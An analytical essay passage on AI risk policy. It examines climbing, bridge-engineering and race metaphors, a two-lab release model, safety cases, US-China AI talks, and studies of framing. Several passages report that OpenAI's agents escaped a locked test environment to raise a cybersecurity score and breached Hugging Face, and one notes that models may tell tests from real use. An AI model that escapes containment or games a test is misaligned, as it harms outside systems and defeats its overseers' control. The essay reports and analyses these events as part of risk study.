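Whether failure is certain depends on how the danger changes over time. If AI has a 2% chance of disastrous failure every year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is under 4%. The point about fallible people and devices implies that the yearly chance stops falling somewhere above zero. If it halves until it reaches 0.1% and stays there, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 12.5%, and few people would call a climber facing those odds doomed.

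*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a civilisation-wide catastrophe is inevitable. It would take both a mechanism powerful enough to cause it and safeguards too weak to stop it. A badly aligned system may lack the permissions to do much, and a company may never deploy a dangerous capability. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, but anyone who claims catastrophe is inevitable has to rule them out.

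Without certainty, the argument depends on the probability of failure and how much harm it would do. The repair in the two-lab case cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Suppose it also lets Lab A build something stronger, so that a failure would do more harm. If the total chance of failure is still 2%, the repair is a mistake only if the later failure would be more than five times as bad as the earlier one, because a 2% chance of five times the harm has the same expected harm as a 10% chance of the original. If the earlier failure would kill everybody, it is hard to see what could be five times worse, though Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI might enslave and torture us instead. They concede in a footnote that if harm has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

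### Whether safety work raises the height of the fall

The premise that safety measures let AI grow more powerful before it fails has some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If labs take that seriously, progress on alignment will remove a reason to slow down, just as chalk lets a climber get higher before falling. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that AI that seems safe attracts more money and so develops faster. The guardrails in Bengio's metaphor carry a similar risk, because drivers may take bends faster when they trust the barrier.

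But the premise treats safety as a single thing. Carlsmith divides it into learning to build stronger systems safely, measuring how dangerous they are, and holding back when necessary. The first resembles chalk, but holding back keeps AI lower on the mountain, and people can measure the danger to know when to hold back.

The chalk example also assumes that the climber can't get much higher without chalk. But a lab that fears its rivals might keep building stronger systems without safety measures. Withholding those measures would then make a fall more likely without reducing its height.

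The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a real accident low on the mountain. The agents had escaped a locked test environment to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused training. So a small, early fall can make people more careful. Yet nobody had to leave out safeguards to get that benefit, since the agents got through the existing ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Safeguards elsewhere therefore helped keep the fall short.

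### Chalk and rope

Cappelen and colleagues also state their argument without the climber, using letters for the failure, the level of power and the safety measure, so its logic doesn't depend on the metaphor. Much of its persuasive force does, however, because most people can picture a novice on a rock face who is bound to fall, while the version with letters gives no reason to think that AI is in the same position. The example also leaves out the obvious advice to climb down, which would be better than either giving or refusing chalk if a fall were certain. Cappelen and colleagues do list a ban on some AI research among the possible consequences of their argument, and a ban is much closer to climbing down than to withholding chalk.

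Chalk is also an odd choice of safety device, because it mainly helps people climb. A rope held by a competent partner lets a climber go higher and also catches her when she slips, so a fall from eighty feet may be no worse than one from twenty. If the example had used a rope, few readers would have wanted to refuse it. Cappelen and colleagues come close to admitting this when they imagine handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. They say that climbing with handles "could be a great idea". Each AI safety measure has to be judged individually on whether it is more like chalk or more like a rope. A technique that makes a model more obedient, and so easier to sell, may be mostly chalk, while limits on what a model can access if it misbehaves are closer to a rope.

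### Turnaround times and Everest in 1996

Guides on Everest set a turnaround time, often one or two in the afternoon, after which everybody goes down even if the summit is in sight. Climbers need enough daylight and bottled oxygen for the descent. Guides set the time in advance because climbers near the summit are tired and short of oxygen, and judge badly how much daylight and oxygen they have left.

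On 10 May 1996 two commercial expeditions, led by Rob Hall and Scott Fischer, tried for the summit of Everest. Jon Krakauer, a journalist climbing with Hall's group, recounts in *Into Thin Air* (1997) that Hall had talked of turning back at one or at two o'clock but never said which. Climbers queued at the narrow places. Three of Hall's clients saw at about 11:30 that they would be too late, turned around and got back to camp safely. Many others kept going past two. Fischer reached the top after half past three, and Hall waited there for a client, Doug Hansen, who arrived after four. A storm caught them on the way down and killed eight people on the mountain, including Hall, Hansen, Fischer and three members of an Indian party on the other side.

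Beck Weathers, a client whose eyesight had failed, suffered along with the late climbers, even though he had stopped well below the summit. He had promised to wait for Hall, was still there when the afternoon ended, and barely survived.

Hansen's history shows a disadvantage of turning back that the rule doesn't remove. Hall had turned him around close to the summit the year before, then encouraged him to return, and Krakauer suspected that Hall found it hard to refuse him twice. Krakauer also wondered whether the two leaders had been playing chicken, each waiting for the other to turn around first. They sold places on their expeditions for as much as $65,000 and competed for the same customers, so r and L applied to the climb after all.

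AI companies have adopted something like a turnaround time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes tripwires, meaning AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks and so should trigger strong and perhaps costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. Deciding early has the same advantage as on Everest. Lab A may estimate L at 2 a year before release and plan to wait, but it may well estimate 40 if it waits until the week of the launch, when staff and investors expect a triumph.

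Everyone on Everest could agree that the two o'clock turnaround time had passed, but a lab's own researchers may disagree about whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, and a test may miss an ability that the model has. A turnaround time also sends the party down, whereas a capability tripwire usually requires only better safeguards before the climb continues. That is more like a rule against leaving camp until the oxygen arrives. It can work if the safeguards exist, but if nobody knows how to build them, the only instruction it gives is to wait.

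Labs must also decide what to do if a rival passes them. In April 2025 OpenAI's framework said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The worry is reasonable, and Fortune reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. But a turnaround time that lapses when another team keeps climbing would have failed on Everest in 1996. The labs that want to pace frontier development have asked for a common rule and a neutral party to check compliance, which neither Hall nor Fischer had.

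The mountain metaphor leaves out most of the people who would be hurt. Someone who falls off Everest endangers companions and rescuers, who all chose to be there, but not people in the villages below. Bengio's car metaphor handles this better because the passengers include his children, his grandchild and his students. But passengers can at least shout at the driver, which is more say than the public has over where AI companies set their thresholds. Tech Policy Press calls these thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which a company might refuse to release a model. Under the commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit, companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from outsiders such as their home governments.

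## Bridge-building in engineering and in diplomacy

Most people exposed to the risks of AI never chose them. They are like drivers on a bridge, who cannot inspect the structure and rely on engineers and officials to determine beforehand that it will hold. Critics who compare an AI system to an untested bridge mean that its developer should have to show it is safe before anyone uses it.

In diplomacy, building bridges means creating contact between governments that distrust each other, or between groups with different aims, and a weak link may be better than none. In the two-lab case, the engineering metaphor concerns how much risk Lab A may impose on the public, whatever its rival does, while the diplomatic metaphor concerns how to raise r, the probability that the rival also waits.

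### Bridges that don't fall down

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has remarked that people in civil engineering just say "building bridges," never "building bridges that don't fall down." On this view, a lab that treats safety as an extra and assigns it to a small separate team has misunderstood what it is supposed to be making.

According to *stuart russell iaseai ama*, an undated summary of a question session, Russell also wants regulators to approve AI systems before release instead of fining companies after a disaster, just as a building cannot open until it passes inspection. The tolerable risk would depend on the harm, and for human extinction he suggests perhaps one in 100 million a year. He expects companies to reply that they don't know how to meet any numerical requirement, so there shouldn't be one. He says that argument would be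 poorly received if made about nuclear power. Bridge engineers can calculate the risk of failure, though, so the argument does reflect a real difference between the two fields.

### How engineers set a target

Engineers have long used safety factors, the ratio of a structure's strength to the load they expect on it. If a beam can carry 194 tonnes on average and the average load is 100, the factor is 1.94. Modern codes also consider how much the strength and the load vary, using a reliability index, β:

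β = (average strength − average load) / √(spread of strength² + spread of load²)

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically fall from their average. If the spread is 16 tonnes for the strength and 12 for the load, the square root is 20 and β is 94/20, or 4.7. When both quantities follow the usual bell curve, the load exceeds the strength about 1.3 times in a million. If the spread of the load doubles to 24 tonnes, β falls to about 3.3 and failure becomes roughly 400 times as likely, though the safety factor is still 1.94.

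The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structures, recommend a β of at least 4.7 over one year for ordinary buildings and at least 5.2 for structures whose collapse would have very serious consequences, such as grandstands. The table shows these targets beside Lab A's two systems.

| Target or system | β | Chance of failure, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurocode, very serious consequences, one year | 5.2 | 0.1 |
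| Eurocode, ordinary structure, one year | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Eurocode, ordinary structure, fifty years | 3.8 | 72 |
| Lab A's repaired system | 2.05 | 20,000 |
| Lab A's flawed system | 1.28 | 100,000 |

Even the repaired system is about 280 times as likely to fail as an ordinary structure is over fifty years. Its failure would also be far worse than a bridge collapse, and the Eurocodes require more reliability when a failure would have worse consequences.

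The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lab A. The Eurocode targets cover variation in loads and materials but not human error. Real bridges fall more often than the targets imply because floods wash away foundations, ships hit piers and designers make mistakes. Lab A's 2% is supposed to include everything that could go wrong. Correcting for this difference would narrow the gap, but hardly by a factor of hundreds.

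### The Tacoma Narrows collapse

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. The bridge had an ample margin by its designers' own measure, since they had allowed for a steady sideways wind pressure roughly ten times what that wind produced.

A twisting motion destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Its deck was unusually narrow and shallow for a span of 2,800 feet, and had solid girders along its sides. Once the deck began to twist, its movement changed the airflow around it in a way that pushed it further with each swing. Calculations of steady wind pressure could not have revealed this force, because it came partly from the bridge's own motion.

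There had been warnings. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and drivers called this one Galloping Gertie because its deck rose and fell in the wind. The state's toll authority hired an engineering professor, Frederick Farquharson, to test models, and days before the collapse he proposed cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved plates to smooth the airflow. The deck had risen and fallen for four months without serious damage, but that was no evidence about how it would handle the violent twisting, which began only on the last morning.

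After the collapse, engineers tested the replacement in a wind tunnel and gave it a wider deck and deep, open trusses. Wind-tunnel tests then became normal for long suspension bridges. Engineers could learn this way because only one bridge fell and nobody died. An AI developer may not have that chance if its first serious failure is a worldwide catastrophe.

### What a known load would mean for AI

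Bridge engineers can list the loads on a structure, such as traffic, wind and its own weight, and estimate how large each is likely to get. The equivalent for AI would be a list of the situations in which a system will act, with estimates of how often each will arise and how much harm the system could do in each. Labs can estimate how often users ask for help with a weapon and measure how often a model refuses, but they can't list every way a capable agent might pursue a goal its developers never intended. OpenAI's agents, for instance, got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

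Testing cannot make up for a missing theory. If a system passes 150 independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 2%. The same confidence in a rate below 1.3 in a million would take about 2.3 million trials without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use. Bridge engineers don't need to test millions of bridges, because they can measure loads and materials separately and calculate the rest. An AI system may also be able to tell a test from real use, in which case even a large number of trials might not show how it behaves in real use.

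Safety cases are the closest AI developers have come to an engineer's calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require one for offshore oil platforms. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments an AI developer might make: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

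The argument that an AI system is safe because it is too weak to do great harm requires the least knowledge of the situations the system will face, just as engineers need not plan for lorries on a footbridge too narrow for them. But this argument stops working as systems grow more capable. Developers then have to rely more on the argument that a system can be trusted, which depends more than the others on a theory of how systems behave that nobody has.

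A safety case forces a developer to write down which loads it considered, which helps only if critics then look for the ones it left out. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe after thirty years of service.

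Some safety engineers think AI companies have not done the necessary safety work. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, complains that they are ignoring fifty years of experience with safety-critical systems. But the same message quotes Russell admitting that he doesn't know how to stop AI systems from misbehaving. The companies could adopt existing methods at once if they lack only discipline, but if Russell is right, those methods would document the most important gap without closing it.

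### The cost of delay and the other builder

People who say that a bridge must hold before traffic crosses it rarely mention what travelers do in the meantime. Travelers can usually take a ferry or the old road, so a late opening is a nuisance. Delaying a useful AI system could do more harm, for example by postponing a medical treatment. Suppose that the rival is certain to wait, and that W is the loss from a six-month delay, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Lab A's expected loss is then 2 + W if it waits and 10 if it releases now, so it should wait only if W is below 8.

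Engineers do take such costs into account. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of structural engineers, recommends a β of 4.7 for major bridges and similar structures where extra safety is cheap, but only 3.7 where it is expensive. The lower target allows a chance of failure about 80 times as high. Engineers therefore trade safety against cost, within narrow limits and before construction starts, although the metaphor suggests that safety is not negotiable.

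The metaphor also leaves out the rival. Delaying a safe bridge doesn't expose people to a dangerous one next to it, but in the two-lab case the rival's flawed system would endanger everybody. If only Lab A obeys a strict limit, the public still faces a 10% risk whenever the rival doesn't wait. Building codes avoid this problem because they bind every builder in the country. A licensing law could do the same for two labs in one country, bringing r close to 1. For labs in the United States and China, the two governments would have to agree on such a law.

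### Agreement without shared reasons

Diplomatic bridge-building can start inside one country, between people who disagree about what is wrong with AI. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look at the divide between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a policy while leaving their deeper disagreement unresolved. Such agreements suit cases where the disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent.

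Stix and Maas give the example of limits on publishing AI research that criminals could misuse. One group might support the limits to protect vulnerable people from abuse, and the other because it fears the open development of very advanced systems. Restrictions on military AI have long had support from both groups. Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept broad agreement on concrete goals and stayed in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

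The two advisers who gave Lab A opposite advice could use such an agreement. One sets L, the loss if Lab A falls behind, at 40, and the other sets it at 2. They may never agree on L, but suppose a joint inspection scheme would raise r to 0.9. The expected loss from waiting would then be 6.8 for the first adviser and 3 for the second, compared with 10 for releasing now, so both would support the scheme and then advise Lab A to wait.

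Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when they stop holding. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the first adviser's expected loss from waiting rises to 11.6, and the second's to only 4. The first would then want to release at once, which might surprise the second, who had thought they agreed. Stix and Maas also warn that agreeing too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy.

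Stix and Maas want agreements tied to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests, because they consider vagueness the worst outcome. If the camps agree only that developers should be responsible, they have stopped arguing about principles without gaining a policy.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow but definite, and neither side had to give up anything it wanted to do.

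Contact between the US and China on AI grew in 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety but announced few details, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Chinese and American negotiators then held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two leaders established a standing dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

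The two governments even left the name of the dialogue open. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue", with almost the same wording otherwise. Each government could therefore join the same talks under its own term. The incident channel was also unfinished. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

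Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both considered guardrails a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a firmer result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the second phrase would exclude a great deal.

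These talks have so far produced a dialogue, a promised channel and two statements about keeping humans in charge of weapons. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's labs. The military statements have little bearing on r, because they do not concern whether a company releases a flawed system. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a more relevant plan to share methods for testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A lab that knows how a rival tests its own systems can better judge whether the rival would notice a flaw and delay the release.

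Whether small gains in trust are enough to make Lab A wait depends on L. The talks would only have to raise r above 0.5 if L is 8, but above 0.83 if L is 40, and nothing the two governments have announced comes close to justifying a value that high.

### Conflict, cheating and verification

The bridge metaphor suggests that both sides want to cross and that only distance separates them. But Washington and Beijing also have conflicting interests. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Contact would not remove that dispute, because each government understands the other's aim well.

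The talks themselves can serve the rivalry. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat whom Chow quotes, defends them because they show where China is going with AI, including its vulnerabilities and how to "exploit" them. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing. The talks can still be useful despite these motives, but a Chinese official who reads Chu's remark has a reason to say less.

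Friendly contact can also raise Lab A's estimate of r without changing what its rival will do. Lab A may then wait when its expected loss from releasing is lower. Verification helps in a different way, because it protects Lab A even when its trust is misplaced. Let d be the probability that Lab A discovers in time that its rival is about to release, and can release first. It then keeps its lead, and its expected loss is 10 instead of 10 + L. The expected loss from waiting becomes

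2r + (1 − r)(10 + (1 − d)L)

The table shows how large r has to be before waiting is the better choice.

| Cost of losing the lead (L) | No verification (d = 0) | Even chance of discovery (d = 0.5) | Near-certain discovery (d = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

If a lab that goes ahead is certain to be discovered, any chance that the rival will wait is enough reason for Lab A to wait too, however much it fears coming second. This is why satellites mattered so much to nuclear arms control. A joint laboratory such as the proposed CERN for AI might give each side a similar view of the other's work, but only of the work done there.

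The calculation assumes that Lab A would abandon its pause and release the flawed system if it caught its rival cheating. A building code would forbid releasing a flawed system, so a lab that took the engineering metaphor seriously would gain much less from verification, unless it discovered the cheating early enough for governments to stop the rival. The incident channel would not give that warning, because a government that broke its promise could also choose not to report the breach.

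## How the metaphors reach AI policy, and whether they change it

A metaphor can reverse the decision in the two-lab case by changing L, the harm from losing the lead, or r, the chance that the rival also waits. Showing that a metaphor has changed a real decision is harder, because people would have to use it often, hearing it would have to change their opinions, and a government or company would have to act differently as a result. Researchers have studied these steps mainly for the race and arms race metaphors, and they know more about how often people use them than about how they affect opinions and decisions.

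### How common the race metaphor is

*Mainframes*, an early study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for a "competition" frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. Most writers who used this frame did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame itself. In the United States, the calls for change came mostly from people in the tech sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

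In a much larger count, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They recorded the competition frame wherever a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They used other search terms for three more frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

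| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common frame, but it appeared in only about one AI article in 75, and more than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames. It led partly because the search counted almost any kind of rivalry, from wars to the hiring of engineers. But the search required a listed word within 20 characters of "AI", which is only three or four words, so it would miss an article that describes a race at length without putting a listed word that close. Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that such extended framing persuades people more than single words do.

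About 30% of the competition articles came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, so companies were describing themselves in much of this coverage. The competition frame's share of AI articles also peaked in 2015 and then levelled out, which is little evidence that the press was growing steadily more preoccupied with a race.

The count ends two years before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for 2025 or 2026. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identify includes whether to speed up or slow down AI, but they sorted the texts by topic, so their results do not show how often people call AI a race.

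Newspapers may be the wrong place to look, because a metaphor that is rare in the news can still be very common in the documents companies send to officials. Transformer reports that OpenAI's comments on the White House AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

### Where metaphors enter policy

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, reviews how analogies influence technology policy and lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool, an alien, electricity and a nuclear weapon. Its summary table has no entry for a race, because it covers descriptions of AI itself and a race describes the competition to build it. The table does include "frontier", as in "frontier model". Few people now hear that word as a metaphor, though a frontier is something people push forward and may have to claim before others do.

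Maas finds that analogies have an influence at five stages:

- **Invention.** Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.
- **Research on effects.** Comparing software code to legal text drew legal scholars into studying code.
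- **The political agenda.** Campaigns that dwelt on gruesome injuries helped to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but campaigns against "killer robots" have been less successful. The definition of AI also determines which measures officials use to judge which country is ahead.
- **The choice of policy.** If officials think of AI systems as products, they will turn to product safety law, which can miss dangers that arise during development.
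- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a "collage tool", which implies copying. Others have compared it to an inspector who measures every picture, which implies fair use.

The evidence that metaphors affect policy is strongest for the courts. Judges often have to decide which older thing a new one resembles. Their choice of analogy affects the result, and they usually explain it in writing. Policymakers can set AI policy without ruling on whether AI development is a race, so the influence of the race metaphor is harder to trace.

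The Pentagon's use of the word "cyberspace" is closer to AI strategy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas argues that the word made the internet seem like another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, and so helped to justify creating US Cyber Command. That is plausible, but the armed forces also had networks to defend and might have created the command anyway. Maas also warns that the power of metaphors is not absolute, noting that most participants in the 2011 crime experiment favored enforcement whichever metaphor they read. The smaller effects in later experiments strengthen his warning.

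### Whether the race metaphor moves opinion

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race on Americans in a 2018 survey experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some participants read one of three short news articles, and a control group read none. One article quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

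Participants then said whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead, which is closest to what politicians usually say, had little effect.

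The Hawking article carried the same warning of war and changed little, so the results don't establish that warnings of war work and nationalism does not. The difference may have come from the person quoted, from Hawking's appeal to common humanity, or from chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. Even if no article had any effect, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

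Support for investing and support for cooperating were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Most participants evidently did not think the country had to choose between them, although those who read the Musk article were more inclined to think it did.

The experiment did not test whether the phrase "arms race" itself makes people more hawkish. Every group, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", so any such effect would not show up as a difference between groups.

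No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have closed this gap by describing the same competition to some people as a race and to others in plain words. The nearest ones vary something else:

- Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage the use of a new technology. Their average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. This shows the effect of having a rival, which is a fact about the world, and not of calling the rivalry a race.
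- *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a randomised experiment that reminded Chinese internet users of the technological conflict. The outcome was their willingness to share data, and not their views on AI policy.
- *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* comes closest to measuring r. About half of 42 people from a Telegram channel first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The group was far too small and unusual to settle anything.

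Larger studies show what people want after years of hearing about the race. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, and the preference held even for AI in warfare. The preference was among the strongest in the United States, while in China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. People in most of the other countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This is roughly what one would expect if people in the two leading countries worry about giving something up, although the study doesn't connect the pattern to a metaphor.

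Polls that seem to conflict over AI leadership and safety are compatible if people want both, as Zhang and Dafoe found, and put safety first when a pollster makes them choose. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2026 found that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important that their country leads in AI, and that they are three times as likely to say China is ahead as to say the United States is. RAND published its survey under the title *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

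Even a small effect on opinion could decide a close vote. Suppose nine directors of Lab A vote on releasing the flawed system, and a metaphor raises each director's chance of voting for release from 46% to 54%, the 8-point gap from the cleanest crime experiment. If the directors vote independently, the chance of a majority for release rises from 40% to 60%. A metaphor of this strength matters less when the vote isn't close. If each director already had a 72% chance of voting for release, the same 8 points would raise the chance of a majority only from 92% to 98%. The metaphor might matter more if it persuaded a chairman whom the others usually follow.

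### Selling the race in Washington

Lobbyists think the race metaphor works. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Transformer reports, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". The year before, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, arguing that it would let China take the lead. Abiri records Senator Ted Cruz saying in Congress that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

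Metaphors do not always persuade officials. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were warning about China and winning contracts. The warnings may have caused the increase, or the Pentagon may have wanted the money anyway and welcomed the support. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported CSET and RAND, both of which the article credits with influencing American chip policy. The same funder has therefore supported people who study the race story, people who report on it and some of the people who promoted it.

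### Whether interests come first

Officials have used the race metaphor to justify opposite policies. Under President Joe Biden, officials who thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, David Sacks argued that winning the race means the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Companies also tend to take positions that suit their business. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that would use them, wants tighter controls. Phenomenal World (2025) gives two reasons for the change of policy, only one of which is about profit. American tech companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad, and the controls were at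 least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews a related dispute. Supporters of the narrative mostly treat AI as a matter of national security, while critics point to the commercial interests it serves.

If a metaphor fits both selling chips and withholding them, it cannot explain why a government chose one over the other. It might still have kept people from considering other options, much as Americans before the Gulf War argued about when to attack Iraq and hardly discussed negotiating. Neither side of the chip debate was asking whether the two countries should slow down together. But the metaphor cannot have limited the options very much, because Yaqiu Wang (2026), who describes the two countries as locked in a modern space race over AI, also reports that they agreed in May 2026 to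 cooperate on guardrails.

An account based only on interests has its own difficulty, because Washington imposed the October 2022 chip controls even though they were bad for Nvidia. According to Transformer, part of the motive was concern about the arrival of AGI and a belief that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. A person could make that forecast without thinking of AI development as a race, but people who already see it as one may accept the forecast more easily.

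Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Private documents.** If executives plan around a race with China in memos that outsiders were never meant to see, they probably believe in it. If China appears only in letters to officials, it is probably a sales pitch.
- **Changes of interest.** If a company keeps talking about the race but reverses its view of export controls when it starts selling to China, its interests are choosing the conclusion.
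- **People with nothing to gain.** Officials and legislators with no ties to the industry should be unaffected by its interests, so a consistent difference between those who think in terms of a race and those who don't would point towards the metaphor.
- **Timing.** Transformer dates American fears of losing to China to Beijing's AI plan of 2017, but CSET found that the competition frame peaked in 2015. Talk of a race therefore came before the event that supposedly prompted it, although CSET also counted rivalry between companies.
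- **An experiment on staff.** A researcher could give congressional aides the same briefing with and without the race metaphor and compare their recommendations. This would still measure advice and not decisions, but the advice would come from people whose job is to give it.

The race metaphor could also affect decisions abroad, whatever its American users believe. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the 2025 White House plan appeared, and a Chinese participant said its opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly argues that the framing is pushing both countries towards mistrust. One remark and one essay are thin evidence, but the mechanism matters for the two-lab case because a lab that advertises its determination to win gives its rival a reason not to wait, which lowers r.

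### An order that Trump postponed and then signed

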